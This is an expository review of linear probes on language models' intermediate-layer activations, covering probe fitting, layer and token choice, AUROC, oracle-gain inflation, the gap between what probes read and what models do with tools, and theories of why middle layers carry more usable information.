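# Intermediate-layer activations of a language model as a representation of what it knows and how it will respond

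## What hidden activations are and how a probe reads them

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Between input and output, the text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long vector of numbers for every word or word fragment. These vectors are the model's hidden activations. Training determines what the numbers represent, without an engineer assigning a meaning to each one. Researchers have found that a very simple classifier fitted to hidden activations, called a probe, can often detect whether a statement in the input is true or predict whether the model is about to answer a question correctly. Fitting a probe leaves the language model unchanged, and running it takes little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels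 and colleagues, 2026) gives this efficiency as a reason for using probes at Google DeepMind, where they are used to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

### From a question to a prediction

Qwen2.5-7B is an open language model with 7.6 billion parameters, released by Alibaba's Qwen team in 2024. When it is given the question "What is the capital of France?", a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary has 151,643 regular tokens, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The question becomes seven tokens, one for each of the six words and one for the question mark. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of 3,584 numbers. At this point the vector for "France" is the same in every sentence.

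What follows is a long series of additions, in the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Every layer performs an attention step and then a feedforward step, and each step computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing hᵢ(ℓ) for the vector of token i after layer ℓ:

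uᵢ = hᵢ(ℓ−1) + attention(h₁(ℓ−1), …, hᵢ(ℓ−1))

hᵢ(ℓ) = uᵢ + feedforward(uᵢ)

Attention moves information from one token to another. It assigns a weight to each token it can draw on, forms a weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens, and adds that sum to the current token's stream. The formula stops at hᵢ because decoder-only models such as Qwen's let a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The vector for the question mark can therefore include information from "capital" and "France", but the vector for "France" can't include any from the question mark. The feedforward step works on each token separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model without any layers could only guess the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Such a model would have no basis for predicting "Paris" from the question mark alone.

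After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and a width of 3,584. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the width for the Qwen2 architecture, which Qwen2.5 keeps, and *Reviser* (2026) lists both figures for Qwen2.5-7B itself. A hidden activation is the vector of 3,584 numbers that one layer produces for one token. The seven-token question therefore produces a grid of 7 × 28 activations, or 702,464 numbers in all.

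Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so the activation after layer 14 is the embedding plus everything the first 14 layers have added. Elhage and colleagues also note that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The 512th entry of an activation therefore has no special meaning. If these vectors represent a property such as truth in a simple way, one would look for it in a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many entries.

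### Which layer, which token

Summarizing the grid of activations requires choosing a layer, a token or a way of combining tokens, and a readout that turns the resulting vector into an answer. Published results can differ in all three choices at once, which makes them hard to compare.

Because models differ in their number of layers, it helps to give a layer's relative depth, the percentage of the way it lies from the first layer to the last. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, layer 14 is at about 50 per cent, and the middle layers, roughly 30 to 80 per cent, are layers 9 to 22. Kramár and colleagues read a single fixed layer from the middle of Gemini. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a model will solve a maths or coding problem, using whichever layer predicts best on data set aside for choosing the layer. *LLM Agents Already Know When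 to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) joins the activations of all layers end to end, which for Qwen2.5-7B would make a vector of 100,352 numbers.

"The activation at layer 14" can mean the residual stream after that layer or the layer's output before it joins the stream. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, used the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units of an attention step. They trained a preliminary probe on each of the 1,024 heads in a 32-layer Llama 2 model and kept only the best few.

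Probes usually read the activation at the last token. Each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token's activation is the only one in a layer that can reflect the whole input. The exact position still matters. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied short statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." and read the activation at the full stop. When they read it at the last word instead, the main variation among the vectors sometimes came from the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. In chat models, the input ends with a few formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried several of these positions, as well as several layers.

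A researcher can also apply a probe after the model has written something. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) describes a probe for errors in tool calls, the commands a model uses to run a calculator, a search engine or other software. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the finished call. Evaluating an existing output this way is easier than predicting one from the question alone.

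A probe can also pool the activations of many tokens instead of reading just one. The simplest method averages the activations of all tokens. In a long input, averaging can hide the signal from a short but important passage, such as two harmful sentences in a hundred pages. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested probes that learn how much weight to give each token, and others that keep only the highest-scoring token.

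### The linear probe and how to fit it

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, comparing them to thermometers placed at many points of a network. At each layer, they fitted a separate linear classifier to predict the image's label. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block probed. The network's last layer was trained to produce these same labels. A language model's last layer has to produce the next token, and researchers usually probe for something else, so one should not expect the same curve from language models.

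For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, w a vector of weights of the same length, and b a single number. The product w · h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the estimated probability of "yes". For one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe has 3,585 adjustable numbers.

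Logistic regression is the standard way to find them. Given N examples with labels y, 1 for yes and 0 for no, it minimises

−(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The sum penalises confident wrong answers heavily. The last term, L2 regularisation, keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit quirks of the training examples. The problem has no false minima where fitting could get stuck.

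A cruder method needs no optimisation at all. Average the activations of the "yes" examples, average those of the "no" examples, and subtract:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

Marks and Tegmark call the result a mass-mean probe, and they explain when it will disagree with logistic regression. Suppose activations had only two entries. True statements centre on (1, 0) and false ones on (−1, 0), but both groups also spread widely along the diagonal (1, 1) because of an unrelated feature such as topic. The difference of means points along (2, 0), so it misclassifies a false statement that the topic has shifted to (1, 2). Logistic regression finds a direction close to (1, −1), which cancels the effect of the topic and classifies that statement correctly. But truth in this example lies along (1, 0), and logistic regression gives a different direction because that direction classifies better. The choice of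 method therefore depends on whether one wants good predictions or the direction along which the model represents the property. Marks and Tegmark also give a correction to the difference of means that uses the spread of the data and, under idealised assumptions, recovers the logistic regression direction.

In practice, logistic regression and the difference of means often score similarly. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared linear methods on true and false statements and found that logistic regression and the support vector machine performed best, while the difference of means was reasonably accurate.

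A small neural network can replace the weighted sum. This nonlinear probe, usually called an MLP probe, computes several weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and combines what remains. It can pick up patterns that no single direction captures, such as a label that is "yes" when exactly one of two features is present. The extra flexibility can also make predictions worse, and in the comparison just mentioned the MLP probes did worse than the linear ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues got mixed results. For one reasoning model at its highest effort setting, the nonlinear probe raised the score from 0.64 to 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing, but for a small coding model it lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.56.

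Alain and Bengio pointed out that a layer can only transform the information it receives about the input, not add to it. A probe measures how easily a simple readout can extract that information. The form of the information matters for this, much as a photograph of a lion is more useful to a person than the bytes of the image file. In a language model, the limit on adding information applies to a layer's activations for all tokens taken together. A single token's activation can still gain information from other tokens through attention.

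### Held-out data and AUROC

With 3,584 weights and, say, 900 examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. High training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the activations encode the labels. Researchers divide their examples into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choices such as the layer or the strength of regularisation, and a test set that they don't use until the end. Choosing the best of 28 layers on the test set would inflate the result, because the best layer's score would be partly due to luck. Liu and colleagues used up to 800 training and 100 validation examples from each of their datasets and tested on the rest. When examples are scarce, researchers can use cross-validation, in which each portion of the training data serves once as the validation set. Lugoloobi and colleagues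 used five portions.

The most common measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. It gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three questions the model answers correctly (the positives), and 0.6 and 0.2 to two it gets wrong (the negatives). The positive scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every positive scores above every negative.

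The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all five were halved, it would stay at 0.83, but a user who predicts "correct" for scores above 0.5 would no longer predict it for any of them, and accuracy would drop from 60 to 40 per cent. Even with a good AUROC, the user therefore still has to choose a threshold. AUROC is more useful than accuracy when one outcome is rare. In the maths tests of Lugoloobi and colleagues, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on 92 per cent of problems at its highest effort setting. A forecaster that always predicted "correct" would be right 92 per cent of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. The linear probe did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.64.

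### What a model knows and what it will do

A probe learns to predict whatever its labels describe, and two kinds of label are easy to confuse. One kind records whether a statement is true, so "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is labelled false no matter what any model does with it. The other describes a model's behaviour, such as whether it will answer correctly, refuse a request or call a tool, and researchers get these labels by running the model and recording what it does. Marks and Tegmark illustrate the difference with a model that is told to answer incorrectly and says Paris is in Egypt, which is a false statement even though the model followed its instructions.

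In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared when language models need a tool with when they call one. They let four models attempt arithmetic problems and factual questions ten times each without tools, and labelled a tool "necessary" wherever a model failed at least once. Then they offered the tools and recorded whether the model called one. Whether a model needed a tool did not match whether it called one on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of the factual questions. They also trained two linear probes on the same activations, one to predict need and the other to predict action. Both worked at many layers and token positions, though the probe for need was weaker on the factual questions. At the last token in the late layers, those closest to the output, the two probes'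 weight vectors were nearly perpendicular.

Unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in a space of several thousand dimensions, and logistic regression also tilts the directions it finds, so the angle alone is modest evidence. A more practical test by Cheng and colleagues gives stronger evidence. On held-out arithmetic problems, they used the need probe to override the model's choice by forcing or blocking the tool call, and mismatches for Qwen3-8B fell from 41.6 to 9.4 per cent. They cite similar findings on refusal by Zhao and colleagues, in which models failed to refuse requests whose harmfulness could be read from the models' activations.

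Sun and colleagues found the same gap with their own benchmark. Their probes read activations at the last input token, before the model had written anything, and predicted whether it would need a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Yet Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which models can solve without tools. Sun and colleagues conclude that models "already know" when they need tools. In both studies, though, tasks are labelled by whether the model fails them without tools, so the label also describes behaviour, but under different conditions. In this literature, "knows" often means only that a probe can read the property from the activations, which is a weaker claim than the everyday meaning.

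*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that the activations revealed which tool a request called for, but a separate text encoder that saw only the request did about as well. The activations could carry that label simply because they reflect what the request is about, even if the model is not preparing a tool call. A probe shows what someone can read from an activation, but finding out whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

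## Experiments that compare layers on the same tasks

The most direct way to find the best layer to read is to vary only the layer, keeping the model, task and type of probe fixed. The first such experiments on language models tested grammar and word meaning. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes for seventeen such tasks on the layers of ELMo, BERT and OpenAI's early transformer. ELMo is a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer like Qwen2.5, but each of its tokens can also draw on later tokens. It learned by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one.

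In the recurrent networks, the first layer was the most useful across tasks, and higher layers became more specialised in the prediction the network was trained for. In the transformers, the middle layers were the most useful, and there was no such steady trend across layers. On many tasks the probes did about as well as the best purpose-built systems of the time. They failed on tasks that needed finer detail, such as identifying the phrases that an "and" joins.

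Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for an order among the tasks. They gave a probe access to all layers of BERT-large, which has 24, and let it learn how much to rely on each one. The probe's input was a mixture

z = γ · Σ s(ℓ) h(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ, γ is a scaling factor, and the weights s(ℓ) are positive and add up to 1. The "centre of gravity" of a task is then Σ ℓ · s(ℓ), the average layer the probe relies on. As a second measure, they let the probe use only the layers up to a given depth and recorded how much its score on held-out data rose with each added layer.

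Across the layers, the tasks followed roughly the order in which engineers used to arrange the stages of language-processing software. Parts of speech came first, followed by syntactic dependencies (which word modifies which), named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

A centre of gravity near layer 12 of 24 can mean that a probe uses layer 12 alone or that it spreads its weights evenly over all the layers. The weights also come only from the training data, so they don't show which layers predict well on new text. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) applied the same mixing method to BERTje, a Dutch model, and to a multilingual BERT. The probe had no information about the order of the layers, yet its weights mostly formed smooth curves over depth. This suggests that useful information gradually builds up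 and then fades across the layers, and that no single layer holds it.

### Where a score peaks and where information arises

A high score at layer 6 doesn't mean that layer 6 worked anything out. It may just be passing on what layer 2 added to the residual stream. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, raised this objection and proposed measuring what each layer contributes beyond the one before it:

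gain(ℓ) = accuracy using h(ℓ) and h(ℓ−1) together − accuracy using h(ℓ−1) alone

They joined the two activations so that a layer would still get credit for new information if it had overwritten something older.

The experiment used seven BERT models, each with 12 layers and for a different language. One task was to find a word's syntactic parent, the word it depends on. In "The old dog slept", the parent of "old" is "dog", and its grandparent is "slept". In English BERT, accuracy for parents peaked at layer 5, but the largest gain came at layer 1, and the first three layers accounted for 79 per cent of all gains. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy peaked at about layer 6 for parents and layer 7 for grandparents, while the largest gains for both came at about layer 2.

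For parts of speech, the two measures put the tasks in opposite orders. Accuracy peaked later for words in a less common role, such as a word that is usually a noun but serves as a verb in a particular sentence, than for words in their usual role (layer 6.1 on average against 3.6). Recognising a less common role takes context, so one would expect it to happen deeper in the model. But the largest gain in accuracy came earlier for these words, at layer 1.3 against 2.1. Apparently the model's first use of neighbouring words already provides most of what the probe needs.

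The best layer also varied considerably between models. For words in their usual role, it ranged from layer 2 in the Turkish model to layer 6 in the German one, and for the less common roles it ranged from 4 to 11. The models differ in training data and other details as well as in language, so Kunz and Kuhlmann don't attribute the variation to the languages. The best layer in one model is therefore only a rough guide to the best layer in another.

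The objection matters more for explaining how the model computes a property, which requires knowing where the property first appears, than for predicting it. For prediction alone, the best layer to read is the one with the highest score, wherever its information came from. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out a weakness in their own measure for locating where a property first appears. The residual stream lets information bypass layers, and the gains would be hard to interpret if accuracy rose and fell repeatedly with depth.

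### Thirty-two text-embedding tasks

Most of this early work concerned small models and grammatical labels. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on more practical tasks. They took a text embedding, a single vector that represents a whole text, from each layer in turn. Their models included BERT, the decoder-only Pythia and Llama 3 families, and LLM2Vec, a set of language models that other researchers had adapted to produce embeddings. They also tested Mamba, a state-space model, which updates a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

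The 32 tasks came from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) and were all in English. Ten were classification tasks, such as recognising the intent of a request to a bank. Nine involved comparing the meanings of two sentences, six grouping texts into clusters, four ranking candidate texts by relevance, and three deciding whether two texts were duplicates or paraphrases.

In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. Skean and colleagues report an average improvement of 2 to 16 per cent, with the best layer often near the middle of the network. The upper end of that range is not typical. An earlier paper by the same group, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), reports average gains of 2 to 4 percentage points for three models. Moving from the last layer to the best one raised the score of Pythia-410M from 49.8 to 53.3 per cent,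 that of Mamba-130M from 46.9 to 50.9, and that of an LLM2Vec model with 8 billion parameters from 64.7 to 66.8.

Most vision models behaved differently. Skean and colleagues probed five image transformers on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of labelled photographs. In four of them (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), accuracy rose through to the last layers. Accuracy peaked at intermediate layers in the fifth, AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image from the patches before it, much as a language model predicts the next token. Skean and colleagues conclude that this autoregressive training makes the middle layers best, and they connect it to a compression of the input at mid-depth.

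Autoregressive training may not be the whole explanation. BERT isn't autoregressive, yet Liu and colleagues had already found its middle layers the most useful. The result for vision models also depends on the images. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested 15 vision models on 18 image datasets in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. On Quickdraw, a collection of quick sketches, intermediate layers beat the last one even in models without autoregressive training. For probes trained on clean photographs and tested on corrupted ones, the best depth moved earlier as the corruption got worse.

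Odonnat and colleagues also probed a ViT model before and after training it further on the target images. When those images differed strongly from the original training data, intermediate layers gave the most accurate probes before the further training, but after it, accuracy rose towards the last layers. ImageNet-1k is close to what many vision models saw in training, and the ViT models in this study had learned from a larger collection that contains it. The last layer may therefore do well on ImageNet-1k because the probe's task resembles the model's training task, as in Alain and Bengio's image classifiers.

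### Inside the layer

Odonnat and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of language model layers so far. They used nine models: Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion, and Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion. The 24 classification tasks came from the multilingual version of MTEB and covered 31 languages. They read eight vectors inside each layer, including the output of the attention step and the residual stream at the end of the layer. The nine models have 284 layers in total, so testing every vector on every task took more than 54,000 evaluations.

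For each evaluation, they averaged the vectors of all tokens in a text except special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning. They then fitted a logistic regression on 8 to 16 examples per label, and repeated this ten times with different examples. The baseline used the residual stream after the last layer. The table gives the baseline's accuracy in per cent, and the change in percentage points when the vectors were taken from elsewhere in the model.

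| Model | Last layer | Residual stream at 60% depth | Second normalization at 60% depth | Best location for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
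| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

Reading the residual stream at 60 per cent depth instead of at the last layer gains only about 0.5 points on average, and it makes Llama 3 1B worse. Reading the output of the second normalization step at the same depth gains 2.4 points and helps every model. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the choice of vector within the layer rather than from depth. The normalized vector still did better at an intermediate layer than at the last in all nine models. Its best depth was around 70 per cent in the Qwen3 models and near 50 per cent in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

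The second normalization step is part of the rescaling that the formulas in the previous section left out. Between attention and the feedforward step, the model rescales the vector u from those formulas:

normalized uⱼ = gⱼ · uⱼ / √((u₁² + … + u_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of entries, and g₁ to g_d are factors learned in training and fixed afterwards. The division gives every token's vector the same overall size, and the factors then stretch or shrink individual entries. The rescaling doesn't change the residual stream, because only the feedforward step receives the rescaled copy.

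For a single token, this step can't add information. It discards the vector's length and otherwise only changes the units of its entries. Its advantage must therefore come from making the vector easier for the probe to use.

Normalizing token vectors before averaging them changes how much each token counts. Suppose a text has two tokens with the vectors (100, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (50, 0.5), which almost entirely reflects the first token. If each vector is first divided by its root mean square, with both scale factors equal to 1, the vectors become (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41). Their average is then (0.71, 0.71), so both tokens count equally.

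The other concerns the probe. An entry with a small numerical range needs a large weight to have any influence, and L2 regularization discourages large weights. With few training examples, a useful entry may therefore have little effect on the probe's predictions just because its values are small. The learned factors can correct some of this. Many researchers correct it themselves by standardizing each entry, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Odonnat and colleagues did this in their vision experiments, but for language they followed the benchmark's procedure, which fits the regression to unstandardized vectors.

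In the vision experiments, the second normalization was the best location in 9 per cent of cases, and a vector inside the feedforward step was best in 65 per cent. This fits the idea that scaling explains much of the advantage in the language experiments, although the models and tasks also differed. A researcher who standardizes each entry, or who reads a single token instead of an average, may well see an advantage of less than 2 points.

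On news articles in Siswati, a language of southern Africa, for example, Llama 3 1B's accuracy fell from 70.8 per cent at the last layer to 51.6 per cent in the residual stream at 60 per cent depth. The normalized vector from that same intermediate layer scored 74.4 per cent, so the relevant information was evidently present, but the probe couldn't use it without normalization. The task has only 80 documents, so its scores are noisy, and this 19-point drop alone lowers the model's average by 0.8 points.

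### Which tasks gain from the middle layers

The results also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Eight of the 24 tasks are about sentiment, such as whether a review is positive. Ten involve identifying the topic of a news article, a tweet or an encyclopaedia entry. The remaining six include sarcasm, clickbait, grammatical acceptability and legal texts. The results of Odonnat and colleagues, grouped this way and averaged over the nine models, are as follows.

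| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Residual stream at 60% depth | Second normalization at 60% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8 | +3.8 | +5.3 |
| Topic | 10 | −1.2 | +1.3 |
| Other | 6 | −1.1 | +0.5 |

Moving from the last layer to 60 per cent depth improved results on all eight sentiment tasks, even in the plain residual stream. The largest gains were 8.9 points on a set of Polish reviews and 6.1 on Bulgarian store reviews. On topic tasks, the last layer was about as good or better. This may be because a text's topic is more closely tied than its sentiment to which words are likely to come next, which the last layer has to represent. But this grouping of tasks was made after the fact, and Odonnat and colleagues didn't design their experiments to test it.

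A fixed location can be a poor choice for a single task even if it does well on average. The second normalization at 60 per cent depth did better than the last layer in 78 per cent of the 216 combinations of model and task. But in Qwen3 1.7B it lowered accuracy at classifying tweets by topic from 66.6 to 57.7 per cent. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, that the information a task needs does not rise or fall steadily with depth, and they take this as a reason to combine layers.

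### Choosing a layer on the test data

The last column of the first table, like the gains of Skean and colleagues, compares the last layer with whichever location turned out best. Odonnat and colleagues call such figures "oracle" gains, because one needs the test results to find the location. If only the layer varies, the oracle gain is

gain = max over ℓ of [ accuracy(ℓ) − accuracy(last layer) ]

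The last layer is one of the candidates, so this number cannot be negative. It will usually be positive even if depth makes no difference.

Suppose a model has 28 layers, and a probe on any of them would classify 60 per cent of new texts correctly. With 400 test texts, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 28 measured accuracies would be about two standard errors too high, or nearly 65 per cent, and a researcher would see a gain of almost 5 points even though the layers are equally good.

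In practice the inflation is smaller, because all layers are tested on the same texts and neighbouring layers produce similar activations, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise further. Odonnat and colleagues chose one location per model for all 24 tasks, which is much safer than choosing one for each task. On the Siswati task, the standard error is about 5 points even if all 80 documents serve as test data, so a difference of a few points between layers is very weak evidence that one is better. The risk of inflation grows with the number of locations compared, and Qwen3 1.7B has 224 (28 layers with eight vectors each).

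Choosing the best residual-stream layer for each model on the test scores gives an oracle gain of roughly 1.1 points, about 39 per cent of the gain in the last column. A fixed depth of 60 per cent gains 0.5. Some of the 0.6-point difference is noise, because picking the highest test score also picks up chance variation, but some is real, because models differ in their best depth. Choosing the layer on a validation set, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did for their forecasts, would separate the two.

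The rule "second normalization at 60 per cent depth" has a milder form of the same problem. Odonnat and colleagues chose it from the test results of the same nine models, so the gain of 2.4 points is probably a little too high. The choice of vector hardly depended on luck, because the second normalization was the best location in eight of the nine models, and the best location in the ninth was the vector computed directly from that normalization. The depth is less certain, since a researcher who had seen only the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models would have picked about 50 per cent, which is too early for Qwen3.

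### Why the two studies found effects of different size

The gains of up to 16 per cent and of 0.5 points measure different things. The first is the largest average gain for any model at its best layer, and the second is the average gain at a depth fixed for all models. It is fairer to compare the 2 to 4 points in the earlier paper by Skean and colleagues with the 1.1 points that Odonnat and colleagues' models gained from the best layer of the residual stream. These gains still differ by a factor of two to four, which remains to be explained.

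Odonnat and colleagues' results for language models don't support an explanation based on the models' age and size. Pythia-410M and Mamba-130M are tiny by current standards, and newer models might have better last layers. But within the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, the gain from using the best location grew with model size. Across families, the gain was largest for Qwen3, which was trained on the most tokens (36 trillion). In vision models, the gains shrank as the amount of training grew, but the models also differed in many other ways.

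The choice of tasks is a better explanation. Only ten of Skean and colleagues' 32 tasks were classification tasks with a trained probe. Clustering, ranking and sentence comparison mostly use distances or angles between the vectors. A few very large entries that are irrelevant to the task distort every distance, but a probe can learn to give them little weight. A last layer could therefore be poor for measuring distances but still usable with a probe. If so, the smaller effect is more relevant to anyone who plans to train a probe.

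The languages of the tasks also matter. Some of Odonnat and colleagues' tasks were too hard for any layer. On a test of whether Swedish sentences are acceptable, average accuracy was 50.2 per cent at the last layer and 50.5 per cent at 60 per cent depth, where guessing between the two answers would give 50 per cent. Such tasks pull the average gain towards zero but provide no evidence about depth. All of Skean and colleagues' tasks were in English, which the models handle best.

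Pooling and scaling can change the result too. Odonnat and colleagues averaged over all tokens, including early ones that can't reflect the rest of the text. The best depth could be different for the last-token activation. The Siswati example suggests that the plain residual stream can also look worse than it is without rescaling. Measuring how much each factor contributes would require running the same models on both sets of tasks, with and without standardized entries.

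### What "middle layers are best" means

In most of these experiments, accuracy rises steeply over the first layers, then flattens, and often falls again towards the end. "Middle layers are best" refers to the flat range, where differences between layers are often too small to matter. In the nine models Odonnat and colleagues studied, accuracy with the normalized vector peaked between 50 and 70 per cent depth, which would be roughly layers 14 to 20 in a 28-layer model such as Qwen2.5-7B. Those layers are a sensible place to start, and a validation set can then identify the best one for a given task.

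The middle layers' advantage over the last layer is usually modest, a few percentage points at most with a trained probe. It is larger for sentiment than for topics, and it can depend more on how one scales the vector than on which layer it comes from. It also doesn't imply that the model works out the property in the middle layers, since much of the information may already be present in the first few. The labels in these experiments all describe the text, such as its grammar, topic or sentiment, so the comparisons can't show whether the same depths are best for predicting what the model itself will do.

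## Theories and measurements of why middle layers carry more usable information

A probe's accuracy typically rises over the first layers of a model and falls somewhat before the last. The rise is easier to explain, because a token starts out with no information about its neighbours and each attention step can bring in more. Researchers have offered several compatible explanations for the decline. One is that the last layers specialise in choosing the next token and lose information that isn't needed for that choice. Another is that the middle layers compress the input, which removes noise and makes the meaning easier to read. A broader account divides the computation into stages, in which the model assembles words, then builds abstract features, then produces an output.

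### Specialisation in the next token

An activation in a middle layer of a decoder-only model helps predict the next token, and it can also affect later predictions through attention in the layers above. No attention step follows the last layer, so the activation there affects only the next token's probabilities. Training therefore favors keeping information that may matter a hundred tokens later in the middle layers, but not in the last layer. Suppose a long, angry film review breaks off after "The film was released in". The next word is probably a month or a year whatever the reviewer thought, so the last layer could lose the sentiment at this token without making the prediction worse.

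Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, used two methods to test the layers of the same models on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They first used the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's output matrix, as if that layer were the last. With this method, the larger models' accuracy stayed roughly flat until 40 to 60 per cent depth and then rose sharply. They also trained a linear probe on each layer. The probes did best at 25 to 75 per cent depth and got worse after that.

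The logit lens favours late layers because training fitted the output matrix to the last one. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, avoided this problem by fitting a separate linear map from each layer to the vocabulary. In six OPT and Pythia models, the error in predicting the next token still fell steadily through to the last layer. The best layer for predicting the next token therefore seems to differ from the best layer for most other purposes.

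This doesn't yet show that the last layers lose anything. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the late layers would have to cancel earlier features or add vectors large enough to obscure them. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found signs of both. Near the output, many feedforward units suppress particular tokens, and the feedforward steps add their longest vectors. A regularised probe could then miss a smaller feature from an earlier layer even if it is still present.

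Other results limit how much specialisation can explain. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, trained probes for sentiment, toxicity and several aspects of grammar and meaning. Accuracy levelled off around the middle of the models and mostly held steady through the last layer. In the 2024 paper by Skean and colleagues, the LLM2Vec model had extra training for embeddings but still did better at some intermediate layer than at the last one on all 32 tasks. Part of that advantage comes from choosing the best layer using the test scores. Its average gain was smaller than in the two models without such training, as specialisation would predict, but the models also differ in size and architecture.

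Mathematical theory offers some reasons why a model would represent concepts along straight directions, which linear probes need. For example, Jiang and colleagues showed that training with softmax encourages this. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that these results cover only the last layer. It also reports that, for sentiment and toxicity, linear probes work best in the middle layers, as does steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change what the model writes. The theory therefore can't explain why probing and steering work better in the middle layers.

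### Stages of computation

Lad and colleagues based their account of four stages partly on experiments with damaged GPT-2 and Pythia models. They skipped a single layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, then compared the predictions with those of the intact model. The damaged models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original accuracy. Damage to the first and last layers did much more harm than damage to the middle ones. Skipping or moving the first layer left the models extremely uncertain about every token, and swapping the last two layers did the same in Pythia.

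| Stage | What the model does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization (first layers) | Joins the tokens of a word or name into one unit | Attention goes to the previous five tokens more than it does later |
| Feature engineering (up to about the middle) | Builds features of the text from context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction |
| Prediction ensembling (second half) | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Units that promote particular tokens appear, and are most common at about 85 per cent depth |
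| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Removes features and candidates it no longer needs | Units that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

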